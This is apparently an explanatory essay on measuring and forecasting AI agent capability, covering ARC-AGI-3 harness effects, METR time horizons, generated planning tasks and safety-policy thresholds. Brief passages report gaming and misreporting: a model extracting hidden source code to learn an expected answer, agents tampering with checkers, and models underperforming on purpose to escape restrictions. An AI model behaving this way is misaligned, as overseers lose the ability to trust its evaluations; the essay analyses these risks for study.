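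Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to as high as 100% within eight months. At launch, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* put frontier AI's score at 0.26%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By mid-November, ARC Prize's results page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps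 for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. It reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup without provider-specific settings to compare models fairly.

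The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is misleading. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning and doesn't work out any moves. The gap in scores is therefore mostly about memory, unlike the gap between a model that plans by itself and one that calls a solver. The higher scores are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can discover unfamiliar rules and plan with them. ARC Prize also observed that the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the state, and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

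Other systems rely more on programs. *Schema* (2026) presents an agent that learns an unknown environment by writing programs that describe it. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose paper won first place in the foundation's 2026 contest, let a model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

Human designers made the ARC-AGI-3 games by hand, whereas Blocksworld instances are generated procedurally. The set is fixed at 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private ones for the competition. Researchers can't produce new games by changing a random seed, so the test relies on secrecy to keep models from memorising the games. It also has no difficulty parameter that researchers could raise to find where GPT-6.2 would begin to fail.

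## Whether difficulty curves can forecast the risk from autonomous agents

Researchers can raise a generated task's difficulty parameter until a model fails, then repeat the test with the next model. If the point of failure moves steadily from release to release, they can extrapolate the trend. AI safety researchers already make such forecasts with handwritten software tasks. They want to know when an AI agent could carry out a long project by itself, such as breaking into a series of computer networks or doing AI research, because people would then have fewer chances to notice a harmful project and stop it.

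### From success rates to a forecast

Suppose that a generator makes instances whose shortest plans have between 10 and 160 actions, and that two models released six months apart have these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Actions in the shortest plan | Model released in January | Model released in July |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 20 | 75% | 90% |
| 40 | 50% | 75% |
| 80 | 25% | 50% |
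| 160 | 10% | 25% |

The January model's odds of success are 9 to 1 with 10 actions, 3 to 1 with 20 and even with 40, so each doubling of the plan length divides the odds by three. Success rates that fall in this way follow a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

Here L is the plan length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls. Real results are never this neat, so a statistics program finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. In the example, h is 40 for the January model and 80 for the July model. If h kept doubling every six months, it would reach 1,280 actions two years after the July release.

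The luck of the draw can easily spoil such a forecast. With n instances, the standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows what this means for the example if each model gets its own random instances at all five lengths. The last three rows are 95% intervals:

| | 30 instances per length | 300 instances per length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at 50% success | 9.1 points | 2.9 points |
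| January model's 50% point | 31–51 actions | 37–43 actions |
| Doubling time | 4–13 months | 5–7 months |
| 50% point two years after July | 230–7,000 actions | 750–2,200 actions |

A risk forecast based on a difficulty curve is almost useless with only 30 instances per length. A generator can make 300 instances as easily as 30, but running a model on 300 costs ten times as much.

Generating more instances doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the 360 instances that Corrêa and colleagues set. If those instances were independent draws, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points. But the model's success rate ranged from 33% in Sokoban to 100% in Spanner, and if we treat the eight domains as a sample of those the researchers might have chosen, the standard error is about 9 points. A forecaster interested in planning in general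 would therefore learn more from new domains than from more instances in the same ones.

### METR's time horizon

A model's ability to handle plans of 80 actions is hard to translate into what it can do in the world. METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. Contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent gets six runs at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, with human time in place of plan length. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour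 horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, the following January. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, puts the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

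Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an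 answer is good.

Extrapolations depend heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon starts at 40 hours, or one work week, doubling every seven months would bring it to about 430 hours after two years, or two and a half months of full-time work. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work.

### The shortage of very long tasks

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the recent pace.

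The main reason was a lack of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 longer tasks, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. With 31 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, as in the invented example with 30 instances. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, the results also give little evidence of where it would start to fail, so the upper limit can be very high. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

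Running each task six times doesn't make up for having few tasks, because a repeated run adds much less information than a new task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an AI's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that a curve like METR's predicts, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

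Generators could relieve the shortage by producing thousands of instances that no current model can solve. But METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them separately. By that standard, a Miconic instance with 470 passengers is probably a short task repeated, because an elevator can deliver the passengers one at a time. A Sokoban level with 80 boxes is a better candidate for a long task, because a push that helps one box can trap another.

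Researchers would also need to know how long people take to complete such a level. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a different benchmark, using a language model's estimates of human completion times, and a single curve fits the results very well. A language model could cheaply estimate times for generated tasks too, but any bias in its estimates would carry over into the time horizon.

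### Does every doubling make a task equally hard?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, the same for all the AIs, and checked its predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The flexible curve scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be sure of.

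The difficulty curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere the curve is close to a straight line. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. A forecaster who looked only at the horizon could see it grow quickly across the flat region and wrongly conclude that the model's improvement had suddenly accelerated.

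When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability instead of its time horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. But extrapolating the trend beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data, is risky. If a month-long task turns out to be hardly more difficult for an AI than a week-long one, the horizon could jump with little real improvement. If it is far more difficult, the horizon could stall while models keep improving steadily.

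A difficulty parameter can mislead in the same way. Going from 20 to 40 boxes may make Sokoban much harder or hardly change a model's chances. But researchers can check this more easily with a generator, since they can make hundreds of instances at each setting and see the shape of the curve.

*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, argues that steady exponential growth comes almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. This is partly true, because the horizon will grow exponentially if tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and each new model solves a few more than the last. The plan lengths in the invented example also double from row to row. But the fit doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so it can't explain why models have improved at such a regular pace.

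The trend is also more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would have made it underestimate the length of those tasks and could have biased the trend.

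### Ord's half-life and the shape of the curve

The 50% point doesn't determine how well an agent does on much shorter or longer tasks, and both matter for risk. People who give an agent important work need a success rate near 99%. Anyone worried about attacks might care about a 5% chance of success on a very long task, because an attacker can try many times.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This resembles a chain of L steps that each succeed with probability p, where the whole chain succeeds with probability p^L. The 50% horizon h, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then works like a half-life, and the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h).

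Ord gave this up in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton let the failure rate change during a task, which amounts to this formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two versions give these success rates:

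| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

On a three-week task, the second version makes success about 60 times as likely as the first, although both give the same horizon. Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but they differ greatly at the extremes. Ord notes that the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability is 20 times as long on METR's curve as on Hamilton's.

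A January 2026 post by METR's Thomas Kwa about misreadings of the time horizon supports the same caution, though it doesn't discuss Ord's model. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

METR's figures are also evidence against a single constant failure rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's original model, it would have succeeded between 40% and 63% of the time on each task, and six runs of the same task would rarely all have had the same result.

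Such differences between tasks could also make the failure rate seem to fall even though it is constant within each task, just as a mix of flawless and error-prone runs makes success fall more slowly than p^L. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures it.

Zhao shows that repeated runs can help. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, the agent should succeed in both short runs more often than in the long one.

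In METR's data, no model's results gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five leading models in the original release, runs started at different times pointed to a rising one. The newer data are less clear, and none of the ten leading models shows a clear rise on tasks with measured human times. Zhao's conclusions also depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones. And a rising rate may mean only that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a human.

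Zhao writes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the question. This is hard to arrange with software projects but easy with a generator. Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they had models keep a running total over longer and longer lists of words. Their experiment does not show whether agents fail at software projects in the same way.

### How extrapolation has done so far

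Cotra's forecast is a good test because it started from METR's trend. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By November models could do tasks of about 40 hours, a working week. The simple extrapolation gave about half the actual figure, and Cotra's adjusted guess was also well short.

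Longer-range forecasts have held up less well. METR's original trend implied a time horizon of one month (167 working hours) in 2030. A horizon of one week in autumn 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach one month around the middle of 2027.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

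This record is a good reason to take fast trends seriously, but it covers a period in which progress sped up. Extrapolating the old trend would have given poor forecasts because the pace changed, and it could change again in either direction. Kwa gives the example of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that has a setting for how quickly growth in the horizon accelerates. Changing that one setting can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

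A generated test would have the same weakness. It could nearly eliminate the sampling error in each model's 50% point, but the forecaster still would not know whether the next two years will resemble the last two.

### From a planning score to real autonomy

The strongest argument for generated planning tasks is probably speed. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on its tasks, whereas a company could run a planning test on every saved version of a model during training and notice a jump in scores before release. *PlanBench* scores, for example, jumped when reasoning models arrived.

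Generated planning tasks may also be harder to cheat on. METR (2026) found that its horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A planning task needs no hidden answer, because the checker accepts any valid plan. An agent with access to the computer might still tamper with the checker or run a classical planner when the test forbids it.

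But planning tasks have complete rules, a clear goal and an immediate verdict, which real work often lacks. METR says that even its own tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. In March 2026, METR reported that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests. Results also vary greatly by field. Kwa estimates that horizons for visual tasks on a computer are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

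*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For the same models, at 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may be due to the projection method, or to requests that no AI could have fulfilled.

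If real work lagged behind benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, the delay would be about 18 months at the recent pace of progress. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, benchmark trends would overstate the rate of progress as well as current ability. Generated planning tasks are even cleaner than METR's tasks, so they would probably overstate both at least as much.

The comparisons by Corrêa and colleagues and by Cheng and Ling cover only planning tasks, so they don't show how closely planning scores track results on realistic agent tasks. A correlation between the two would not be enough to support a forecast, because newer models do better on almost everything. Researchers would need to find out whether models that plan unusually well for their general ability also do unusually well on long projects. Until someone shows that they do, the link between a planning curve and autonomy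 rests mainly on the plausible idea that long projects require looking ahead.

Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can also be used for training. Developers who train on the tests can weaken the link further, because the next model's 50% point may rise sharply while its ability to run a project hardly changes.

A model might also fail on purpose, for instance if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions, and generated puzzles are easy to recognise as tests. Researchers could look for signs of this, such as failures on easy instances alongside successes on hard ones, or an abrupt drop in success at one puzzle size. But models that were not failing on purpose have also shown erratic results and sudden drops, and a model could hide its ability by failing as a weaker model would.

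### What a planning test could trigger

AI companies have safety policies that call for extra precautions when a model crosses a stated threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for AI research in Anthropic's policy of July 2026. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Neither condition includes a planning score or a time horizon.

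The evidence about this threshold has come from inside Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the cause was uncertain. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic says only that it may do so imminently. METR's estimate surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues so much that, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all now forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027.

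Outsiders can't easily check how fast AI research is going. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. A generated planning test has the advantage that anyone with access to a model could run it and publish everything, but it would measure one part of research ability, not the speed of research.

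METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to what the threshold covers. METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. But METR did not intend the evaluation to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

A planning test could reasonably trigger one of these slower evaluations. A company might commit to a full agent evaluation whenever a model's 50% point on private domains rises well above the trend. In the invented example, a model half a doubling above the expected point would stand out clearly with 300 instances per length, but with 30 the gap could easily be due to chance.

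It would be much riskier to use the score to decide whether a company may release a model. An agent with a high score may still fail when goals are vague, people are uncooperative or feedback arrives months later. A low score doesn't show that an agent is safe, because one that plans badly by itself may be able to call a planner or write a search program, and some harmful projects need persistence more than foresight.
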